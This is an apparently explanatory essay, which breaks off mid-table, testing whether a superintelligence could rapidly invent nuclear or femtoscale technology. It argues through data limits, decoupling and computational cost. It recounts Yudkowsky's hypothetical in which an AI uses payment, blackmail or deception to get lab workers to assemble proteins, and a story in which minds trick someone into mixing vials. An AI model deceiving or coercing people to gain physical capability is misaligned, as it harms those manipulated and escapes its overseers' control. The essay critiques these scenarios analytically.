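# Could software alone produce nuclear or femtoscale technology?

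## The claim, and the scales it spans

Femtoscale technology, or femtotechnology, is hypothetical technology whose designed parts would measure about a femtometre (fm), which is 10⁻¹⁵ metre, roughly the size of a proton. Nobody has built any, and physicists do not know whether anyone could. Nuclear technology, which uses the reactions or energy states of atomic nuclei, has existed for about eighty years and includes reactors and experimental fusion devices. Some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could start from ordinary computers and develop radically new technology within days or weeks, mostly by thinking. At least one has suggested that this technology might be made of nuclear matter.

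### What the proponents wrote

The speed in this claim comes from a book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in which Yudkowsky (2006), an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sketched one way for a very fast mind to gain power over the physical world. The AI first masters protein folding well enough to write DNA strings whose protein products do chosen jobs. It emails the strings to laboratories that make DNA to order, some of which advertised 72-hour turnaround, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the vials they ship. The proteins form a crude machine resembling a ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. This machine takes outside instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and builds a better machine. That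 machine builds a better one in turn, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, which is machinery that can assemble things, including copies of itself, from individual atoms. Yudkowsky added "or beyond", and estimated that the whole process would take "on the order of a week".

Yudkowsky counted that week from the moment the AI can solve protein folding, so it covers deliveries and assembly but not the time the AI takes to become that capable. He also offered the scenario as a guess. An AI running a million times faster than a brain would have some 19,500 years of thinking time in the same week, and he supposed that it would find a better route than his.

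All of this is chemistry. DNA, proteins and the machines at the end of the chain are arrangements of whole atoms, and no step changes their nuclei. Nuclear physics appears in the chapter as an analogy. To illustrate how abruptly a self-improving AI might take off, Yudkowsky describes how Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. He chose molecular nanotechnology because molecular operations are fast and atoms provide a ready supply of precise parts. Only the words "or beyond" leave room for technology at smaller scales.

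The nuclear part of the claim comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and futurist. In *There's Plenty More Room at the Bottom* (2011), he considered building things from degenerate matter, which makes up most of a neutron star. This matter is packed so tightly that the pressure resisting further compression comes from the quantum rule that no two identical particles of matter can share a state. Goertzel suggested that an "only slightly superhuman AI" with a talent for physics might make "a few small breakthroughs in computational physics" and so work out how to keep such matter stable at Earth's gravity. This could lead to femtometre-scale computers that could run a far more powerful AI.

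Goertzel had doubts about the suggestion himself. He wrote that nobody yet knew whether degenerate matter could exist at normal gravity. He added that even where physicists believed they had the right equations, the calculations were too hard for the tools of the day, and that in some cases rival theories probably gave different answers. Such disagreement weakens his suggestion more than he acknowledged, because better computing would speed up each theory's calculations, but somebody would still have to find out which theory is right. In *Nanotechnology Gets Real*, an earlier essay written from the vantage point of 2002, he had called femtotechnology "a pipe dream for the moment". By 2011 he was more favourable, though he asked physicists only to look into the possibility.

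Neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel claimed that a program could reason its way to nuclear-scale devices in days. Yudkowsky gave a timetable of about a week, but for chemistry. Goertzel's goal was nuclear, but he gave no timetable beyond the hope that the wait "may not be all that long". The claim combines Yudkowsky's timetable with Goertzel's goal, and an argument that supports the timetable for proteins does not by itself support it for nuclei.

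In the strict sense, "software alone" means a program that acts on the world only through the computer it runs on. Yudkowsky's AI also has email, money or leverage, commercial laboratories, a courier firm and a person with a beaker. This looser version, a program plus whatever it can order from the existing economy, is fairer to test because a proponent actually described it. It works for proteins because a DNA synthesis company takes in a text file and sends back matter arranged as the file specifies, but no company does this for protons and neutrons.

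More recent proponents also give experiments a place. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that an AI would have to spend time on physical tests, but disputes how much they would slow it down. *Physical Superintelligence*, an openly promotional announcement by a founder of the company of the same name, promises an AI that reasons like a theorist and also "tests like an experimentalist". Hardly anyone who has thought about the matter defends the strict version. People still disagree about whether the experiments are a minor delay or most of the work.

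### Three different claims

"Software could produce nuclear technology" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The claim can mean that software could rediscover known nuclear physics. This is true but unimportant, because a system can learn that physics from the existing literature. Textbooks set out the theory, and laboratories publish large libraries of measured cross-sections, which express how likely a given nuclear reaction is in units of area. A harder question is whether a system could derive nuclear physics from data that make no explicit reference to it. Success would reveal a good deal about the power of inference, but it would produce no new technology.

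The phrase can also mean that software could improve existing nuclear technology, for example by designing a better reactor or a better way to control a fusion device. In this sense, the answer is a matter of degree. Nuclear engineers have relied on simulation for decades, and a better simulator or a more capable designer should help them. The devices use known nuclei and reactions that have already been measured. The open questions are how far design can advance without new measurements, and how long it takes to build and fuel a device once it has been designed.

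The claim can also mean Goertzel's idea that software could invent devices with working parts a femtometre across. Nobody has seen a structure that could serve as such a part, and such structures may not exist.

Success at one of these is weak evidence about the next. An AI can reduce a reactor's fuel costs using physics that has already been measured, but that physics would not cover femtoscale devices. Conversely, if femtotechnology turned out to be impossible, an AI might still speed up fusion research a great deal. Nobody disputes that software can rediscover published physics, so the argument is about improvement and invention.

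### What nuclei are, and why they are so hard to handle

An atom is a small, heavy nucleus surrounded by a cloud of electrons. The nucleus consists of protons, which carry positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Physicists call both nucleons. Each nucleon consists of quarks, which nobody has ever observed in isolation. A proton has two "up" quarks and one "down" quark, and a neutron has one up and two down.

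Different forces bind matter at different scales. The electromagnetic force holds electrons to nuclei and atoms to one another, so it accounts for all of chemistry and every material an engineer can buy. The strong force, carried by particles called gluons, binds quarks into nucleons, and a residual part of it binds nucleons to their neighbours in the nucleus. This residual force is powerful but fades away within a few femtometres. Protons also repel each other electrically over longer distances, which is one reason nuclei cannot grow indefinitely large. The weak force can turn a neutron into a proton or the reverse, and it causes some kinds of radioactivity. It also undermines the parallel with Yudkowsky's ready supply of parts, because a neutron outside a nucleus decays after about 15 minutes on average.

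*Femtotech* (de Garis, 2016), a proposal for computing with quarks and gluons, gives the size of an atom as about 10⁻¹⁰ metre and that of a nucleus as about a hundred-thousandth of that. Physicists know of no basic constituents of matter at the scales in between, which is why Goertzel passed over them. An engineer who has mastered atoms therefore cannot work down to nuclei by gradual refinement, as chip makers have worked down from micrometres to nanometres.

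Energy makes the gap wider still. Physicists measure small energies in electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy that an electron gains in crossing one volt, and in millions of electronvolts (MeV). Quantum mechanics ties energy to length, because every particle behaves partly as a wave, and a wave cannot pick out details much finer than itself. Shorter waves carry more momentum, hence more energy. For light, and for any particle moving close to the speed of light, the energy E needed to resolve a length L is roughly

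E ≈ ħc / L

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. In units that suit nuclei, ħ is 6.58 × 10⁻²² MeV-seconds and c is 3.00 × 10²³ femtometres per second, so their product is 197 MeV·fm. Set L to 1 fm and the energy comes out at 197 MeV, or about 200 MeV.

A transistor in a modern processor works at a little under one volt, so it gives an electron just under 1 eV. Resolving a single femtometre takes about two hundred million times that energy.

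| Object | Approximate size | Energy to resolve that size (ħc / L) | Energy typically at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small feature on a chip | 10 nanometres (10⁷ fm) | 20 eV | about 1 eV per electron |
| Atom | 0.1 nanometre (10⁵ fm) | 2,000 eV | a few eV per chemical bond |
| Large nucleus | 10 fm | 20 MeV | about 8 MeV to remove a nucleon |
| Nucleon | 1 fm | 200 MeV | about 300 MeV to reach its first excited state |

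These are rules of thumb, and the results depend on the convention. Requiring a full wavelength to fit inside the length, which means using Planck's constant without dividing by 2π, gives energies about six times higher. The physicist Paul Davies seems to have had a similar convention in mind in his book *Superforce*. A LessWrong question, *What would Femtotechnology, attotechnology, yoctotechnology and planck level technology be theoretically capable of*, quotes him as matching the diameter of a nucleus, about 10 fm, to the mass of a particle called the pion. That mass is equivalent to 140 MeV, close to the 124 MeV that the full-wavelength rule gives for 10 fm. Davies adds that exploring the inside of a proton takes at least ten times the proton's own mass-energy, or more than 9,000 MeV. A technology of quarks and gluons, such as de Garis has in mind, would thus be considerably harder to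 inspect than one built from whole nucleons.

The last column of the table follows from the same physics. A particle of mass m confined to a space of size L must move, with a kinetic energy of about (ħc/L)² / 2mc². For an electron in a space the size of an atom, this is 3.8 eV, about the energy of a chemical bond. For a nucleon in a space of 1 fm, it is 21 MeV. That is why chemical processes involve a few electronvolts and nuclear processes involve millions. No design can change this, because the energy depends only on the particle's mass and the size of the space.

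In femtotechnology, whatever holds a designed structure of nucleons together has to withstand energies of this order, while a chemical bond breaks at a few electronvolts. A molecular machine of the kind Yudkowsky described could not grip a nucleon and set it in place, because the machine's own bonds would break at energies millions of times lower. His "or beyond" is therefore a further claim that needs its own argument. A particle accelerator, which is made of ordinary atoms, does reach nuclear energies by giving a particle many successive pushes, but it does so in a beam, which is far from assembling parts.

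Picking out a detail one femtometre wide takes 200 MeV, but setting off a nuclear reaction can take almost no energy. A neutron at room temperature carries about a fortieth of an electronvolt, and its wavelength is greater than the width of an atom, yet it can split a uranium-235 nucleus and release tens of millions of times the energy of a chemical reaction. Reactors rely on this, with engineers arranging tonnes of material so that enough neutrons hit enough nuclei, without aiming at any particular nucleon. So the comparison with the transistor counts heavily against building femtoscale devices but hardly at all against improving reactors.

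### The five steps

For software to produce new technology of this sort quickly, five things have to go right:

1. Data: existing measurements must contain enough information to settle the physics that the design depends on.
2. Calculation: available computers must be able to work out from that physics how the nuclear matter in question behaves.
3. A stable structure: nature must allow an arrangement that does the job and lasts long enough to be useful.
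4. A means of acting on nuclei: the software must be able to reach equipment that can make the arrangement.
5. Time: whatever experiments and construction are still necessary must fit into days or weeks.

The fast version fails if any step fails. Perfect data don't help if the calculation would take longer than the computer will last. A flawless calculation may show that the structure flies apart, and a sound structure may be impossible to assemble. If five independent steps each had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed 59% of the time. At 50% each, that falls to about 3%. The steps are surely not independent, so these figures only illustrate how the odds shrink and are not estimates.

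Yudkowsky knows this kind of argument, and in the same chapter he warns that every added detail makes a story less probable but more persuasive. He answers that his scenario is just one path, and that an AI that finds one path blocked will choose another. This is a good answer for proteins, because there are other laboratories if one refuses the order, and a chemist can think of molecules that are not proteins. But the five steps apply to every path, since any femtoscale device needs a stable structure and a means of making it.

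Yudkowsky also has a deeper reply, about the limits of human foresight. Someone playing chess against a much stronger player can predict the result but not the moves. Similarly, he argues, people may be confident that a superintelligence would reach a goal without being able to say how. The analogy holds as long as the goal is known to be reachable, as a win is in chess. Nobody has seen a working femtoscale machine, and if none is possible, greater intelligence would not help to build one. Yudkowsky also advises designers of safe AI to assume that it has, in effect, magic. He presents this as a conservative engineering assumption, like designing a bridge for a heavier lorry than any that will cross it, rather than as a forecast about nuclei.

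The consequences of a failure depend on which step fails. New experiments can supply missing data, a later machine may be able to run a calculation that is out of reach today, and engineers can build equipment that does not exist yet. Each of these remedies turns a week into years or decades, but the slow version of the claim could still be true. More time cannot solve a failure of stability, because the strong force does not permit the structure at all. Improving existing reactors avoids this problem, because their fuel already exists and works. The doubts there are about the data, the building and the time.

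## What can be inferred from data that already exist

People who expect a superintelligence to need few experiments often start from the idea that human scientists waste most of the information in what they observe. The best-known version of this idea is Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, now in his essay collection *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and people of Einstein's ability are common. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one each second, with a timing that lines up only as seen from Earth. After a month and a half, this has produced 4,194,304 bits. Physicists come to suspect that the bits form a picture, a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later, and others follow. The physicists compare them to work out how the objects move and what laws might govern them, and the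 fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

The senders are rather dim aliens who seem to be running the human universe as a simulation, and for them the pictures are video frames, moments apart. The humans stand for a fast AI and the aliens for its makers. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He then claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. It would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics, he says, but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

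Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that would need infinite computing power. It starts with every computer program that could generate the observations, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, and drops the programs that get an observation wrong. He concedes that even this method has limits. On average, one new bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than a compressed copy of it, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He argues only that these limits are far above anything people achieve, which is surely right. The limit on correlation matters most for nuclear technology, because even centuries of webcam footage would depend hardly at all on the inner structure of nuclei.

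The story relies less on pure inference than the apple passage suggests, because the humans' technology depends on experiments the aliens published. After millennia of study, the humans still do not fully know the aliens' physics. They talk their way onto the aliens' internet and read a few physics papers, learning "far more from their experiments than they had". They solve the local equivalent of protein folding and trick someone into mixing the vials only after reading these papers.

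### Three frames of a falling apple

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, answered the apple passage at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that after three frames the AI would consider Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. That is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal admits that other readings are possible. The defence of this reading is that merely writing down a theory achieves nothing, since a monkey at a typewriter could do it.

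titotal grants that the first few frames would teach a great deal: that there are objects, that they occupy three dimensions, that they can accelerate. After that the returns shrink fast, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The frames also lack the one thing Newton's law is about, which is that masses attract each other. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Each accelerates at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared and would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too low, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish did detect the attraction between masses in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out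 draughts.

A viewer who sees everything fall at the same rate also has simpler explanations than Newton's. The ground might pull equally on all objects, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen mass about 25 orders of magnitude larger than anything in the picture.

Relativity is much further out of reach. At the Earth's surface it adds a small correction to Newton's formula for the acceleration g of a falling object:

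g = (GM / R²) × (1 + GM / Rc² + …)

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The quantity GM/c² is half the Earth's Schwarzschild radius, the size to which someone would have to squeeze the planet to make a black hole. *The deep space quantum link*, a paper on physics experiments with satellites, puts that radius at about a centimetre, and 0.89 cm is closer. Half of this, divided by 6,371 km, is 7 parts in 10¹⁰. If an apple drops one metre in a picture 1,000 pixels high, the correction moves it by 0.7 nanometres, or less than a millionth of a pixel.

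A better camera would not solve the problem, because the apple still falls with a constant acceleration when Einstein's correction is included. The AI cannot tell that this acceleration is slightly too large unless it already has GM and R to ten digits. Even with those values, it would need a great deal of data. Each measurement with random error σ gives, on average, about 0.7 (ε/σ)² bits of evidence for an effect of size ε. With an error of one pixel and 30 frames a second, the webcam would need about 3,000 years to collect one bit in favour of Einstein over Newton. Averaging over the apple's whole outline might cut the error a hundredfold and the time to about four months, provided that no draught disturbed the apple and the camera's clock never drifted. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by several parts in a million, which is thousands of times the effect.

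Even the weakening of gravity with distance is barely detectable over small heights. Phillips, in *Building light nuclei from neutrons, protons, and pions*, explains that the school formula for the energy needed to lift a weight, mgh, is the first term of a series. The next term is smaller by the ratio of the height to the Earth's radius, which is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for a height of one metre. When a reader suggested that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in a three-dimensional world, titotal agreed that it was worth considering but replied that three frames contain no evidence that gravity varies with distance.

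### Proposing a theory and choosing one

The best objections in the comments on titotal's post concern what a reasoner has learned before seeing the first frame. One reader pointed out that Newton's theory and Einstein's predict almost the same attraction between masses, so observing that attraction cannot favour Newton. People may find Newton's theory simpler only because they learn it first. A mind that had spent lifetimes on the geometry of curved spaces might find Einstein's equations just as natural. titotal answered that anyone programming a falling apple would use a constant g instead of either theory. The reader's argument is stronger, because a law that is slow to compute can still be short to state, and Solomonoff's scheme scores a law only by its length.

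Another reader argued that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples or grass, because both depend on chemistry. A reasoner who worked out which laws permit life might therefore favour quantum mechanics and relativity from the start. titotal replied that both pictures in the post were computer graphics, and that the software behind them contained neither theory. This does not fully defeat the argument, since somebody had to make the pictures, and the existence of picture-makers narrows the range of possible laws. But the argument from life supports only a broad kind of physics and provides few of the numbers an engineer would need.

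Much of the quarrel disappears once one separates thinking of a theory from having the evidence to pick it. By Bayes's rule, the odds between theories A and B after seeing data D are

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is the odds before the data arrived. If both theories give the frames the same probability, the middle ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A superintelligence could list general relativity at the first frame, as Yudkowsky wrote, and have no more reason to believe it after a million frames. Listing the theory is enough to make his sentence correct, but not to build anything, because a designer has to commit to one theory's predictions.

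Shortly before Einstein finished general relativity, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that also treated the speed of light as a limit and was mathematically simpler. It implied that gravity does not bend light and that it turns Mercury's orbit slightly in the wrong direction. The theory was consistent, so ruling it out required astronomical measurements.

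In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), published a year before the story, Yudkowsky considered how much evidence it takes to find a correct theory. Singling out one hypothesis among 100 million takes about 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. Yudkowsky argues that when the right equations first occurred to Einstein, Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick them out from all the others. He is unlikely to have had exactly enough, so he probably had far more, and his confidence before the eclipse test was reasonable. This is a convincing account of where correct theories come from, but it relies on knowing that Einstein was right. Nordström had much the same evidence and arrived at a theory that turned out to be wrong.

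The number of bits in an image can also overstate how much it reveals about physics. A reader of titotal's post cited Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws of physics would fit into about 500 bits, while one high-definition frame holds about 50 million. Nearly all of those bits record colour, lighting and noise. titotal compares the frame to a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on. Another reader noted that the learner must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more bits than the laws. A learner that looks for the shortest total description might therefore prefer odd laws that need little further description to produce the picture over true laws that need a lot.

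In June 2022 a user of the forum LessWrong tested the story on a small scale. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave the forum's readers a binary file and two weeks to work out the process that had generated it. They did it in two days. One reader recognised that the file was a list of 2,095 decimal numbers in a standard computer format. Others noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones, and somebody then wrote a short program that reproduced the file exactly. In *Alien Message Contest Solution* the organiser took this as evidence of the power of intelligence, but thought the puzzle was too easy because the encoding was familiar and the file held the entire run of the hidden process "rather than being a series of measurements from a much larger system". Data about nature are always measurements from a larger system, and no pixel in a webcam video directly records the state of a nucleus.

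### Why nuclei hardly show in everyday data

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a theorem about how heavy particles affect physics at energies too low to create them. The heavy particles can change the values of constants in the low-energy theory. Their other effects shrink as a power of the energy divided by the heavy particle's mass. Physicists have to measure the constants anyway, and low-energy experiments cannot show how much of each value comes from heavy particles. This is called decoupling. The theorem has conditions and can fail for particles that interact more strongly the heavier they are, but the same separation of scales appears throughout physics.

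An effective theory describes phenomena at one energy scale and absorbs the effects of smaller scales into constants, whose values usually come from measurement. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Manohar, 2018) gives the example of engineers, who design bridges using the measured elasticity of steel and don't need to know about the Higgs boson. Effective theories work because phenomena at low energies cannot probe the details of structure at short distances. Phillips calls this a fundamental tenet and thinks that physics would otherwise be impossible without a theory of everything. The same principle hinders attempts to infer short-distance structure from low-energy data. If many theories of the nucleus are compatible with the same properties of steel, studying steel will not show which one is true.

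Hydrogen, with one electron and one proton, is the simplest place to look for a nucleus's effect on ordinary matter. Manohar notes that a physicist can calculate its main energy levels from a single fact about the proton, its electric charge. Greater accuracy requires the proton's mass, then its magnetic strength, then its radius, each of which is one more number to measure. The radius changes the energy levels by a fraction of order

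(r_p / r_b)² ≈ (0.84 fm / 52,900 fm)² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where r_p is the proton's radius and r_b is the Bohr radius, the typical distance between the electron and the proton. The shift amounts to a few billionths of an electronvolt. A correction proportional to the ratio itself would be some 60,000 times larger, but Phillips shows that the symmetry of the proton's charge rules it out.

Manohar works through a similar case that shows how little detail extra precision reveals. An observer measures the electric field of a small cluster of charges from far away. The field is a sum of terms, each smaller than the last by the ratio of the cluster's size to its distance. If the observer is 100,000 times as far away as the cluster is wide, which is also the ratio of an atom's width to that of its nucleus, measurements good to ten digits determine nine numbers about the cluster. Five more digits add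 only seven. It is far easier to learn more by moving closer than by measuring more precisely.

Extremely precise measurements of atoms can reveal some properties of the nucleus. Spectroscopists have measured one transition in hydrogen to about 15 digits, so the size of the proton shows clearly in their data, though most of its structure does not. According to *Short Range Interactions in the Hydrogen Atom* (2018), the radius is only one of many numbers that describe how the proton's charge is distributed, and extracting it leaves the rest unknown.

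Physicists can measure the proton's size more precisely by replacing hydrogen's electron with a muon, a particle about 200 times heavier that orbits about 200 times closer. This makes the effect of the proton's size 40,000 times larger, or about one part in 100,000. *The Lamb shift in muonic hydrogen and the proton radius* (Peset and Pineda, 2015) sets out the theory that converts the resulting energy shift into a radius. In 2010, experimenters in Switzerland reported the first such measurement, 0.84 fm. The accepted value, from ordinary hydrogen and electron scattering, was 0.88 fm. Later work has mostly favoured the smaller figure. Some theorists had already extracted about 0.84 fm from old scattering data, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that a better reasoner could have found the answer there. But other analyses of old data gave the larger value, and physicists needed an accelerator to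 make the muons that exposed the disagreement.

An observer who knows what to look for can sometimes see further. The weak force shifts hydrogen's energy levels by only about 10⁻¹³ eV, but it is the leading cause of differences between an atom and its mirror image, because the electromagnetic and strong forces treat left and right alike. Phillips gives another example. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described beta decay, the form of radioactivity in which a neutron turns into a proton, with a theory that had one measured constant, G_F. Physicists now know that

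G_F = g² / (4√2 M²)

where M is the mass of a heavy particle, the W boson, and g is the strength of its interactions. Had Fermi suspected such a particle, he could have estimated its mass. Taking g to be about 1 gives roughly 120,000 MeV, and in 1983 experimenters found the W boson at about 80,000. That is an impressive reach for data from ordinary radioactivity. But the measured constant fixes only the ratio of g to M, so the estimate depends on a guess about g.

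### The published record of nuclear physics

These limits would not stop an AI that can read existing research. titotal concedes that no real AI would be as constrained as the one in the apple example. Physicists have spent decades using accelerators and reactors to reach the energies needed to study the structure of nuclei, and much of the resulting data is public. The International Atomic Energy Agency coordinates EXFOR, an international library of measured nuclear reactions, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, releases recorded collisions from the Large Hadron Collider. A connected AI would start with these data and the journals, so it would not need to deduce Newton's laws from an apple.

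For work on existing reactors, this archive covers most of what a designer needs. It also contains the accepted theory of the strong force, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which has only a few constants, namely the strength of the force and the masses of the quarks. If QCD holds for a proposed arrangement of nucleons, the necessary law is already published, and the difficulty is in the calculation rather than the data. This is the strongest argument that proponents of fast invention can make, and it doesn't require inferring physical laws from very little data.

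Existing data have gaps that matter for femtotechnology. Experimenters recorded what they were looking for. The large detectors at CERN, for example, keep only a small fraction of collisions, using criteria that physicists set in advance, and permanently discard the rest. Other measurements have never been made. Free neutrons decay within minutes and are hard to gather densely, so nobody has fired neutrons at a target made of them. Physicists instead infer how two neutrons interact from reactions that also involve other particles. A design built largely of neutrons, like Goertzel's degenerate matter, would depend heavily on that inference. Better analysis might extract more from the indirect data, but it cannot recover events that no detector recorded.

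### Einstein, Mercury and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares defend reasoning from old data in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. Their example is general relativity. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested the theory with photographs of stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, which showed the Sun's gravity bending starlight by the predicted amount. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for these results, because the theory already accounted for Mercury's orbit. They think scientists insist on new observations because people are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat, and that a better reasoner would give old evidence its full weight.

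The Mercury evidence was very strong. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the planet's elliptical orbit was turning about 38 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. Later measurements raised the figure to 43. Le Verrier, whose calculations had already led astronomers to Neptune, suspected unseen matter near the Sun, and observers searched in vain for a planet there. In 1915 Einstein's equations yielded 43 arcseconds with no adjustable constant. The anomaly had been in print for 56 years, and a faster thinker might have explained it decades earlier. Agreement with old data proves much less when theorists have fitted constants to those same data, as they usually do in nuclear physics.

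The relativistic correction for Mercury is about 2.6 parts in 10⁸, only some forty times the correction for the apple. Old data revealed it because it accumulates over about 415 orbits a century, in a near vacuum, and because Le Verrier had observations going back to 1697. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Einstein worked from very little data. He used few numbers, but they included some of the most precise measurements of his time, and astronomers had spent generations collecting them.

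In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that general relativity waited eight years for its test, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. The delay was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he first published a figure for how much the Sun bends starlight. That figure was half the correct one. An expedition went to observe an eclipse in 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped it. If it had succeeded, its photographs would have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time. Einstein was one of the best reasoners in the history of physics and still made this error, which he corrected himself through further theoretical work.

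### Hoyle and the carbon nucleus

A 1953 prediction by the British astronomer Fred Hoyle is closer to the subject because it concerns a nucleus. Stars make carbon from three helium nuclei. Two join to form beryllium-8, and the third has to arrive before the beryllium breaks apart, in around 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. Hoyle calculated that stars would produce far too little carbon this way unless the carbon-12 nucleus had an excited state at about 7.7 MeV. This is just above the combined energy of the three helium nuclei, so the state would make capture of the third nucleus much more likely. Since the universe contains a lot of carbon, he concluded that the state must exist. He persuaded Ward Whaling's group at the California Institute of Technology to look for it, and they found it at 7.68 MeV. The modern value is 7.65 MeV.

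Hoyle could get from the abundance of an element to the energy of a nuclear state because the reaction is extraordinarily sensitive to that energy. Its rate varies roughly as

exp(−E / kT)

where E is the height of the state above the energy of three separate helium nuclei, about 0.38 MeV, and kT is the typical thermal energy, about 0.0086 MeV at 100 million degrees. If the state were 0.1 MeV higher, the rate at that temperature would fall by a factor of about 100,000. A rough figure for the amount of carbon is therefore enough to locate the state quite precisely. Decoupling does not hide it, because the insides of stars are hot enough for nuclei to react, and the carbon survives as a record of what happened there.

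Hoyle predicted an energy state of carbon by combining the fact that carbon exists with laboratory measurements of beryllium-8, estimates of how fast carbon turns into oxygen, and models of the temperature inside stars. Some earlier experiments had reported a state near that energy, but a more recent one had not found it, so Whaling's measurement settled whether it existed. An AI with the same data might well have made the prediction sooner, and the experiment that tested it used equipment that already existed.

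Hoyle reasoned backwards from carbon, which nature had already made in bulk. Nobody has found any product of a femtoscale machine, or of the structures that might serve as its parts, so an AI would have no equivalent starting point. It would have to calculate forwards from QCD, or from an effective theory fitted to ordinary nuclei, and the result might not hold for matter that nobody has observed.

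## How much ordinary computers can calculate

An AI that calculates forwards from known laws may need no new data, but it does have to finish the calculation. The law for electrons in atoms, molecules and solids is a century old. Erwin Schrödinger published it in 1926, and it looks simple:

HΨ = EΨ

Ψ is the wavefunction, which assigns a number to every arrangement of the particles. The squared size of that number gives the probability of finding the particles arranged that way. H, the Hamiltonian, is a mathematical operation that represents every contribution to the energy, such as the particles' motion and the forces between them. Solving the equation means finding a Ψ that H only multiplies by a constant, E, which is the system's energy. The solution with the lowest E is the ground state, which a cold system normally settles into.

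A physicist can use the equation to check a proposed Ψ, but the equation doesn't show how to find one. Hydrogen, which has a single electron, has an exact formula. Nobody has found one for helium, where two electrons repel each other, yet numerical methods give the equation's lowest energy for helium to more than 30 digits. Computers can therefore work without a formula, but the amount of arithmetic grows so fast with each additional particle that it becomes too much for them.

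### How fast the description grows

Electrons repel each other, so the likely position of one depends on the positions of all the others, and physicists can't solve for them one at a time. The wavefunction has a separate value for every joint arrangement. On a grid with K points along each dimension, one particle has K³ possible positions, and N particles have K^(3N) joint arrangements.

In a follow-up to the post about the falling apple, titotal worked this out for table salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so even a coarse grid with K = 10 requires storing 10⁸⁴ numbers before any work on the equation begins. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

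titotal's other example, titanium dioxide, comes out at 10³⁰⁰⁰, but this assumes 1,000 electrons in the crystal's repeating unit. The common form, rutile, has 76, which gives 10²²⁸. The formula also ignores a saving. Electrons are identical, and swapping two of them changes only the sign of the wavefunction, so most of the numbers are copies of others. With this saving, and allowing for the two directions of electron spin, salt needs about 10⁶² numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. That is still hopeless.

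Better hardware hardly helps with this kind of growth. On the coarse grid, each extra electron multiplies the count by 1,000, so a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only one more electron. Some particles have only two relevant states, like a spin that points up or down, and describing N of them takes 2^N numbers. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a thousand times the computing power can handle only about ten more of these particles. At 16 bytes per number, fifty of them need about 18 million gigabytes of memory, and sixty need about a thousand times that.

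Nucleons obey the same kind of equation. For the 208 nucleons in the most common isotope of lead, the coarse grid requires 10⁶²⁴ numbers before counting spin. Lattice QCD starts from quarks instead, which brings other difficulties.

### Calculating a band gap

Physicists avoid this growth by solving an easier equation, which gives less accurate results. titotal illustrates the loss of accuracy with the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors also depend on it. titotal asks how long a computer would take to find the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1%, given only the material's composition and crystal structure.

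The usual method is density functional theory (DFT). It replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. The theory includes a term for the interactions between electrons, but nobody knows its exact form, so physicists approximate it. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas. A more elaborate method, GW, calculates how the other electrons rearrange around a given electron and partly shield its charge.

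The computing work grows roughly as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW. titotal assumes a 128-core machine that takes one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 outer electrons, typical of a crystal with about ten atoms in its repeating unit. For simplicity, titotal also assumes that the two methods' computing times differ only in these exponents.

| Outer electrons | Time with LDA | Time with GW |
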